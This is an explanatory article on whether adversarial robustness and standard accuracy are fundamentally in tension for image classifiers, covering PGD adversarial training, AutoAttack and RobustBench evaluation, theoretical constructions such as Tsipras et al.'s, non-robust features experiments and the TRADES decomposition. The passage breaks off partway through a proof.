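# Whether Adversarial Robustness and Accuracy Are Fundamentally in Tension

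## What do standard and robust accuracy measure, and what drop was observed?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct label when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. A classifier here is a function that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, and it is nearly always a neural network trained on labelled examples. Ordinary networks have almost no adversarial robustness. Since 2017 researchers have had a training method that makes networks much more robust, but the resulting networks have usually made more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. This is the robustness–accuracy trade-off, and researchers disagree about whether it comes from the images themselves, the amount of training data, or only the methods tried so far.

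Most of the evidence comes from two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs at much higher resolution.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number runs from 0 to 255, though programmers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an image that the network mislabels, despite being very close to one it labels correctly. Closeness is measured by a norm of the change from one image to the other. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The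 perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make in the chosen norm.

The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, each by at most 8 levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 limits the total change instead, so an attacker could shift a single number by half its range or every number by a little over 2 levels. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took these budgets from earlier work, where the aim was that no allowed change should alter the true label. They grant that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in any wider sense.

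### Two error rates

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly (papers also call it clean or natural accuracy). Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The corresponding errors are whatever remains. For a classifier f, and an image x with label y drawn from some distribution, they are

R_std(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

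R_rob(f) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here y is always the label of the original image, a convention that some researchers dispute.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that R_rob(f) ≥ R_std(f) for every f, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong also counts as a robust error. The two errors are equal at ε = 0.

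This inequality compares two scores of the same classifier, so it does not establish a trade-off, which is a relation between different classifiers where the one with less robust error has more standard error. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image has standard and robust errors of 90% on CIFAR-10, so it is useless even though there is no gap between them. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network for robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it made fewer standard errors than an ordinary one. The inequality still held for that network, although training for robustness had not reduced its standard accuracy.

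### Training against an attack

The method behind most robust networks is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a smooth stand-in for the number of errors. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image by the worst loss within the budget:

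minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training on the results of that attack. Neither has an exact solution for a neural network. For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the ℓ∞ norm goes as follows:

1. Start from the training image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
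2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input numbers, that is, whether raising each number would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters.
4. Project back: clip any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

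The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2 levels each, with ε set to 8 levels. The optimiser then updates the weights using the perturbed images as training data. The method is slow because each weight update needs several extra passes through the network.

The inner loop isn't guaranteed to find anything close to the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still gives the min-max problem as the common formulation of recent methods, with many variations in the attack, the loss and the data.

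### Why attack results only bound robustness from above

Every image on which an attack succeeds is vulnerable, but the attack can miss other vulnerable images. Even if the network correctly labels all thousand perturbations that an attack tries on an image, another might fool it. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

How far measured robust accuracy exceeds the true value depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% for one CIFAR-10 network under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Computing the true value exactly is infeasible because, as Croce and colleagues point out, the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound by showing that no allowed perturbation can change the label on at least a certain share of images,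 but this bound is often far too low. Occasionally the proven and measured figures are close, as with a small five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard that has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, though its standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

Weak attacks inflated robustness estimates in the early literature. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its labels, but it can make the gradient round to exactly zero. PGD then stalls, which makes the network look robust.

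Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect, aimed at several wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

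Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with deterministic outputs and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. The network from Mądry's group scored 44.04%, against a reported 47.04%, so the conjecture about PGD was not far off for that network. Other models dropped much further. One with 92.82% standard accuracy had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have made the trade-off look small, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 26.93%. A model should pass this kind of test before anyone claims that it avoids the trade-off.

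RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, give random outputs or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without making the network more robust. The leaderboard also records the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, which can be below the AutoAttack figure even for strong entries. One entry falls from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a variant of PGD adapted to its kind of network, and another falls from 71.28% to 64.20%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool, but researchers sometimes shorten it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of the four attacks and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its scores about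 half a point too high.

### The drop that started the debate

The figures that framed the early argument are from CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues set them side by side in 2019, using results that go back to the 2017 work on adversarial training:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
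| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy, training images | not reported | 100% |

Of the 10,000 test images, adversarial training raised the number classified correctly under attack from 350 to 4,580. It also raised the number misclassified without an attack from 480 to 1,270, a factor of about 2.6. With a test set of this size, the random choice of images could shift accuracy by a few tenths of a point, so the 7.9-point drop in standard accuracy is not noise. The two robust figures are upper estimates, for the reasons above, but the standard figures don't have this bias because measuring them requires no attack.

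Oddly, the table's training rows show that the adversarially trained network labelled every training image correctly, even under attack. It lost accuracy only on images it had not seen. These numbers are old, and the best entries on RobustBench now stand near 94% standard and 74% robust accuracy, but the question of whether robustness and accuracy are fundamentally in tension remains.

### The Bayes classifier and its robust counterpart

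Determining whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable requires a standard of comparison that does not depend on a particular network or training set. One such standard is the Bayes classifier, which returns the most probable label for each input and so has the lowest possible standard error for a given distribution. Its error need not be zero, since the same blurred image might be a cat in some cases and a dog in others. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier's error on CIFAR-10, because only samples from the distribution are available.

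The classifier with the lowest robust error is harder to find. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, observe that it cannot be determined point by point. Changing the label assigned to one input can change whether any input within ε of it counts as robustly correct, so all the labels have to be chosen together.

The classifier with the lowest standard error can differ from the one with the lowest robust error, even in one dimension. Suppose 80% of examples belong to a class whose values follow a normal distribution around −1 and 20% to a class around +1, both with standard deviation 1, and an attacker can shift any value by up to 0.5. The Bayes classifier puts the cut-off at about 0.69, with a standard error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%. Moving the cut-off to about 1.39 minimizes the robust error at 18.6% but raises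 the standard error to 13.7%. In effect, the attacker moves the two classes closer together, which makes the input weaker evidence, so the best robust rule favors the more common class more strongly. If the classes are equally common, a cut-off at 0 minimizes both errors. Dobriban and colleagues derive optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes in higher dimensions and also find that the trade-off grows with the imbalance between classes.

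### Four claims under one name

"Trade-off" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often turns up in support of another.

1. No classifier has both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy. This is a claim about a distribution and a budget, and unlimited data would not help. A proof can establish it for a distribution that someone writes down, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. For real images, the evidence that bears on it is how far apart the classes lie, and a single classifier with both properties would refute it.

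2. The classifier with the least robust error is less accurate than the Bayes classifier. This too concerns the distribution, but the loss might be tiny, with both classifiers excellent. Testing it means comparing two optima, which takes either a known distribution or a general bound. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove such a bound for two-class problems under regularity conditions. The distance between the two decision boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. That limits the damage as ε shrinks, though it gives no figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

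3. Limited data does not suffice to learn both, even if a classifier with both exists. Here the evidence consists of proofs about sample size and experiments that vary the amount of training data. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and saw the gap in standard error shrink as the subsets grew. The theory is much less encouraging about quantities: Morris and colleagues extend their bound to finite samples, but the number they require grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, and at 3,072 dimensions no dataset comes near it. That many samples are enough for their proof; they do not show that a learner needs them.

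4. Current methods do not reach both. Benchmarks bear directly on this claim, and a better method can overturn it at any time. It also needs a fair baseline, which Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, finds missing from most robustness papers. Bunzel compared robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points of standard accuracy, depending on the dataset and the norm. The 2019 table is evidence of this kind as well. A gap between two trained networks is compatible with a better one that nobody has trained yet, so neither comparison can establish that no such classifier exists.

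## Can a data distribution force robust classifiers to be less accurate?

The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues wrote down in 2018 is very simple, and much of the later argument starts from it.

### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

The task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. An attacker may change every number by up to ε = 2η (an ℓ∞ budget).

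With d = 10,000, η = 0.03, ε = 0.06 and p = 0.95, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features cancels most of the noise, leaving a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so guessing the label from that sign gives 99.87% standard accuracy.

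The attacker now moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This is only 6% of each feature's standard deviation, but it moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging rule's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The strong feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign, and a rule that uses only that sign is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Theorem 2.1 of the paper shows that no classifier can get the best of both rules by combining the evidence. Any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) when ε is at least 2η. The proof uses only the attack just described, which gives an example of one class exactly the weak features of the other.

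1. Let u be the classifier's error rate on unmodified examples whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two labels. The standard error is pu + (1 − p)v.
2. Attack an example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1. The result has exactly the distribution of an unmodified example with y = −1 and a wrong strong feature. The classifier still answers +1 only if it would make an error on an unmodified example of that kind. Averaged over the labels, this happens with probability v.
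3. By the same reasoning, an attacked example whose strong feature is wrong looks like an unmodified example of the other class whose strong feature is right. The classifier labels it correctly with probability u.
4. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u.
5. Multiply the standard error by p/(1 − p) to get pv + p²u/(1 − p). Because p is at least 1/2, this is no smaller than pv + (1 − p)u. So if the standard error is at most δ, accuracy under attack is at most pδ/(1 − p), and robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under one particular attack.

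With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so 99% standard accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The 19% comes from the 5% of examples on which the strong feature is wrong. To reach 99%, a classifier must get at least four-fifths of these right, which means following the weak features over the strong one. But an attacked example whose strong feature is right looks just like one of these, so the classifier follows the weak features there too and is right at most a fifth of the time.

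The following figures are for four rules in the worked example. The Bayes classifier uses both x₁ and the average. When the two disagree, it follows x₁ only if the average is within about 0.005 of zero.

| Rule | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ceiling from the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Sign of the average | 99.87% | 0.13% | 2.6% |
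| Coin flip between average and x₁ | 97.4% | 47.6% | 48.8% |
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The proof uses only probabilities under the distribution itself, with no assumptions about the network, training method or sample. The result therefore holds for every function from inputs to labels, and unlimited data would not change it. Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on the threshold for each. Under this distribution, no classifier can reach 99% on both standard and robust accuracy, but 95% on both is possible. Robustness lowers standard accuracy by about five points.

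The construction's robust classifier is equally accurate with and without an attack, whereas the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the early debate lost nearly half its accuracy under attack. So the construction offers an explanation for the lost standard accuracy, but not for the low robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues also analysed training in this setting, for linear classifiers with a support vector machine's loss, which penalises examples too close to the boundary. With η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the loss under attack gives an accuracy of p on both measures. The attack reverses the average contribution of each weak feature, so any weight on one raises the loss, and adversarial training sets all those weights to zero. Adversarial training therefore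 finds the robust rule that the theorem allows, and the drop in standard accuracy is not due to a flaw in the method.

### Stripes as wide as the budget

Zhang and colleagues gave a second example, which has no noise. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This interval is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier reproduces the stripes and has a standard error of 0. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the attacker can always change the prediction, and the robust error is 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a standard error and a robust error of 1/2, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

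The tradeoff here is more severe than in the first result. In the distribution with the strong feature, a robust classifier gives up five points of accuracy but is still good. With stripes, the most robust classifier is no better than guessing, so the first of the four claims (that no classifier has both high standard and high robust accuracy) holds in full.

The tradeoff also depends entirely on the width of the stripes. If each is ten times as wide as ε, the attacker succeeds against the Bayes classifier only near the edges, on about 20% of inputs, while the constant classifier still gets half of them wrong. Once the stripes are more than four times as wide as ε, no classifier has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. Merging a stripe with its neighbours removes two vulnerable edges, which together cover 4ε of the interval, but it mislabels the whole stripe, which is wider than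 that. At that point the robust error is still well above zero, but giving up accuracy can't reduce it.

### Gaussian classes

Both examples look contrived, and it is fair to ask whether a trade-off also appears in distributions that statisticians use for other purposes. The simplest is a pair of normal distributions with means +μ and −μ and the same variance in every direction. Dobriban and colleagues found the optimal robust classifier for it against an ℓ2 attacker whose budget is smaller than ‖μ‖. If π is the share of the positive class, the rule is to answer "positive" when

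(1 − ε/‖μ‖) x·μ > q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

Setting ε = 0 gives the Bayes classifier. In the earlier example with an 80:20 split, the factor in brackets is one half, which is why the best cut-off doubled. When the classes are equally common, q is zero, so the factor makes no difference and there is no trade-off.

The difficult part is proving that no nonlinear classifier does better. The robust error on a class is the probability of the region where the classifier gets that class wrong, widened by ε on every side. Of all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, half-spaces gain the least probability when widened. Dobriban and colleagues therefore replace both of an arbitrary classifier's decision regions with half-spaces, and show that these overlap enough for a single straight boundary to replace both. So for every classifier, including any deep network, there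 is a linear one whose standard and robust errors are no higher. Varying the cut-off of that linear classifier gives every optimal trade-off between the two errors.

A third class makes the tradeoff worse. In one example, three classes lie on a line, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The Bayes classifier assigns the middle class an interval around zero, and an attacker can push points across either end of it. Dobriban and colleagues show a case where a classifier that never predicts the middle class has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, even though it gets that whole 30% wrong. The best robust classifier can also change abruptly when the parameters change slightly, which never happens with two classes or without an attacker.

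CIFAR-10 has balanced classes, so the two-class result gives no reason to expect a loss there. But that result also assumes the same variance in every direction, and without this assumption the trade-off returns even for balanced classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the exact condition. The Bayes classifier weights the inputs by Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, while the best robust classifier uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. If the features are uncorrelated, the Bayes classifier divides each mean by that feature's variance, and the robust one first adds τ to every variance.

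Suppose, for example, that one feature has mean 2y and standard deviation 1, another has mean 0.3y and standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The second feature is more reliable, because its mean is three standard deviations from zero instead of two, but the attacker can move it by more than its mean. The Bayes classifier gives the second feature fifteen times the weight of the first and reaches 99.98% standard accuracy, but only 28.6% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier, for which τ is about 0.26, gives the second feature the smaller weight. Its standard accuracy is 98.6%, which is 1.4 points lower, and its robust accuracy is 94.5%, which is 66 points higher.

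If all the variances were equal, adding τ would scale every weight by the same factor and change no label. Kumano's condition generalises this. Let r be the number of different variances among the directions that carry signal (formally, the distinct eigenvalues of Σ onto whose eigenspaces μ has a nonzero projection). Robustness reduces standard accuracy exactly when ε > 0 and r is at least 2. Real image features presumably do not all have the same variance, so the condition is easy to meet, but it does not measure the size of the loss.

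The theorem concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. Kumano trains one on many such two-class tasks, then, without changing its weights, gives it labelled examples of a new task and has it label another input. The loss of accuracy remains even with infinitely many tasks and examples, provided the network has at least r layers. In experiments with ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

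### An exact curve for linear regression

In linear regression the whole trade-off has a formula. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, take inputs x whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and outputs y = x·θ₀ + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The task is to choose weights θ that predict y with a small squared error. Up to a common scaling, the standard risk is

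SR(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε does best by pushing x along θ in whichever direction makes the existing error larger. This adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of the error, and averaging the square gives

AR(θ) = SR(θ) + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π) ε‖θ‖ √SR(θ).

The true weights θ₀ minimise the standard risk. The adversarial risk also contains the length of θ, so shorter weights can reduce it. Every optimal compromise between the two risks provably has the form θ₀/(1 + γ), where γ depends on the noise, the adversary's budget and the importance attached to each risk. These predictors keep the direction of the true weights but shrink them.

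Javanmard and colleagues plot the case ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, where the true weights have a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Shrinking the weights to about 52% of their length lowers the adversarial risk to its minimum of 1.76 but raises the standard risk to 1.23. No amount of data takes adversarial training past this curve, but they prove that it reaches the curve as the number of examples per parameter grows, if one varies the training budget.

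The trade-off here depends heavily on noise. Without noise, the formulas give no trade-off for budgets below √(2/π), or about 0.8, because the true weights then minimise both risks. The result also carries over poorly to classification. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier with its cut-off at zero changes none of its labels, so this shrinkage would neither protect it nor reduce its accuracy. The regression curve is therefore a poor model of image classifiers, though it does show that a trade-off can be exact and complete in a textbook problem.

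The losses described so far persist even with unlimited data. A milder conflict can arise with finite data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies the fastest rate at which any method's excess error can fall as the number of examples n grows, in the worst case over a broad class of distributions. For a certain range of budgets, no classifier can achieve the best rate for both standard and robust error. Both excess errors still go to zero. In one example, the penalty is a factor of order n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples if the constant is 1.

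### What the constructions assume

The tradeoff requires a budget about as large as the useful signal. In the first construction, ε is twice the mean of a weak feature. If ε were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the averaging rule would keep 97.7% accuracy under attack and beat the strong feature on both standard and robust accuracy. At ε = 0.03, its accuracy under attack would fall to 50%. Trained networks show a similar dependence on the budget. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured 92.2% standard accuracy after ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 caused no loss (99.36%, against 99.31% after ordinary training). These results are consistent with larger budgets letting an attacker cancel more of the signal, but a training method that handles large budgets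 badly would produce the same figures.

The classes also have to touch or overlap. The stripes touch, and normal distributions overlap everywhere, if only slightly. Later work checked this on real data by measuring distances between images of different classes, but a sample can look widely separated even when the classes overlap. In a sample of 60,000 examples from the first construction, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one number, which is over 60 times ε, yet the theorem still applies to the distribution behind the sample.

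Finally, the trade-off requires that the robust evidence be insufficient by itself. If p were 1, the strong feature would give 100% standard and robust accuracy and the trade-off would vanish, even though the weak features would be as predictive and as fragile as before. Many researchers believe that images resemble this case, because people seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle cues that people ignore. That reply is reasonable for the last few points of accuracy but less convincing for the large losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

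### Do real images contain such features?

A first piece of evidence comes from linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, a pixel is useful roughly when its correlation with the label is at least ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels, then added progressively weaker ones. Standard accuracy rose and robustness fell, as in the construction. They acknowledge that some of the weakest correlations may be accidents of a finite training set.

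Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same thing in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the perturbation δ for each input to make y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the construction above, a weak feature is non-robust because its average is 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it.

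Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so their main experiment isolates the non-robust ones indirectly:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random and perturb the image, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target.
3. Give the perturbed image the target class as its new label. To a person, the new training set consists of ordinary pictures with nonsensical labels.
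4. Train a new network on this set from scratch and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new network scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network would have learned nothing useful and scored about 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish, the score was 87.9%, against 96.6% for training on the original data.

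One objection is that the perturbations may also add a trace of robust features from the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment, in which the target is always the next class in the list, is harder to explain this way. Every cat is labeled "deer", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. The network trained on this data scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

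The features also seem to come from the data rather than from the quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. Architectures that did better on the ordinary test set after this training were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by attacks computed on the original network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, each from a different kind of imaging, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

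Not every adversarial example works like this. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing that generalises, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases separately as "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes a broader objection, which *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises as the claim that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only under supervised training. This affects whether they should be called "features", but matters much less for the trade-off, since standard accuracy is usually the accuracy of a supervised classifier.

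A more serious problem is that the existence of these features does not imply a trade-off. The relabelling experiment would also succeed on the first construction with p = 1, where one classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe a distribution in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and robust. Such classifiers may be hard to find for other reasons, and Nakkiran built problems where only a complex classifier can be both accurate and robust. A trade-off requires non-robust features to correct mistakes that robust features leave behind.

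Their other experiment comes closer to testing this, because it tries to remove the non-robust features. It starts from an adversarially trained network. For each training image, the researchers take an unrelated image and alter its pixels until the network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to the original. The altered image gets the original's label. What it shares with the original should be mainly the features that the robust network uses. They then train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks. As a control, they repeat the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. On the CIFAR-10 test set, with ℓ2 budgets, the results were:

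| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so fragility is at least partly a property of the data. These scores predate AutoAttack, but when a model was trained on a version of the rebuilt set whose images started from noise, attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered its robust accuracy by at most two points.

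The standard accuracies are harder to interpret. The network restricted to robust features lost 10 points. The control lost almost 8, and its images contain few robust features of the right class because they mostly resemble the unrelated pictures they started from. The experiment doesn't show whether removing either kind of feature lowers accuracy because each corrects some of the other's mistakes, as a trade-off requires, or whether rebuilding an image from a single layer loses information of both kinds.

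There is also evidence that non-robust features cause some mistakes. *Natural Jammers* identifies a set of unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors there to misleading non-robust features. Standard networks are still more accurate overall, so these features help them on balance, but the measured drop in accuracy for robust networks is the net result of gains on some images and larger losses on others.

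## What does the TRADES decomposition show?

A classifier can fail a robustness test either by mislabeling the original image or by labeling it correctly and then changing its answer under an allowed perturbation. Zhang and colleagues built a theory on this split and used it to derive a training method, TRADES, with a setting for how much standard accuracy to give up for robustness. The theory is a reasonable guide to training, but it gives much less support to the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable.

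### Two kinds of robust error

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where a classifier's answer switches from one label to another. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of this boundary. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

R_rob(f) = R_std(f) + R_bdy(f).

To derive it, take any labelled image and look at what the classifier does within the budget:

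- If it mislabels the original, the image is a standard error. It is also a robust error, because the attacker may leave the image alone.
- If it labels the original correctly but mislabels some allowed perturbation, its answer changes somewhere between the two. The image therefore lies within ε of the boundary, which makes it a boundary error and a robust error.
- If it labels the original and every allowed perturbation correctly, there is no error of any kind.

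So every robust error is either a standard error or a boundary error, never both. This holds for any classifier, distribution, budget and number of classes.

Applied to the 10,000 test images behind the early CIFAR-10 figures, the split looks like this:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before any attack (standard errors) | 480 | 1,270 |
| Right at first, wrong under attack (boundary errors) | 9,170 | 4,150 |
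| Right even under attack | 350 | 4,580 |

Adversarial training added 790 standard errors and removed 5,020 boundary errors, a net reduction of 4,230 robust errors. The boundary counts are lower bounds because the attack may have missed some vulnerable images.

### A bound that training can minimise

Training can't minimise these counts directly. A tiny change to a network's weights usually changes none of the predicted labels, so the gradient of an error count is zero almost everywhere, and finding the minimum is NP-hard in general even without an attacker. Researchers instead minimise a smoother function called a surrogate loss. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the network outputs a single score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The surrogate φ is a function of the product f(x)y, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A common choice is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(1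 − α, 0).

A surrogate loss is useful only if minimising it doesn't favour the wrong label, which classification calibration guarantees. Suppose 80% of the examples at some input are positive. A score of α there has an average hinge loss of 0.8·max(1 − α, 0) + 0.2·max(1 + α, 0). The lowest possible value is 0.4, at α = 1. If the score can't be positive, the lowest value is 1, so preferring the wrong label raises the average loss by at least 0.6. A loss is classification-calibrated if requiring the wrong sign raises the lowest possible average loss at every input where the two labels are not equally likely. The hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses are all classification-calibrated.

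The excess surrogate loss also limits the excess standard error, through a function ψ that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work. If the standard error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by θ, the surrogate loss must exceed its minimum by at least ψ(θ). For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a network within 0.02 of the minimum loss has a standard error within 2 percentage points of the Bayes classifier's. For the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so being within 0.02 of the minimum only guarantees a standard error within 19.9 percentage points.

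Theorem 3.1 combines this exchange rate with the identity. Let R\*_std be the Bayes classifier's error, R_φ(f) the average surrogate loss and R\*_φ its minimum. For every distribution, every classifier and every λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R\*_std ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)f(x′)/λ ) ].

The proof is short:

1. By the identity, the left-hand side equals the excess standard error plus the boundary error.
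2. Calibration bounds the excess standard error by ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ).
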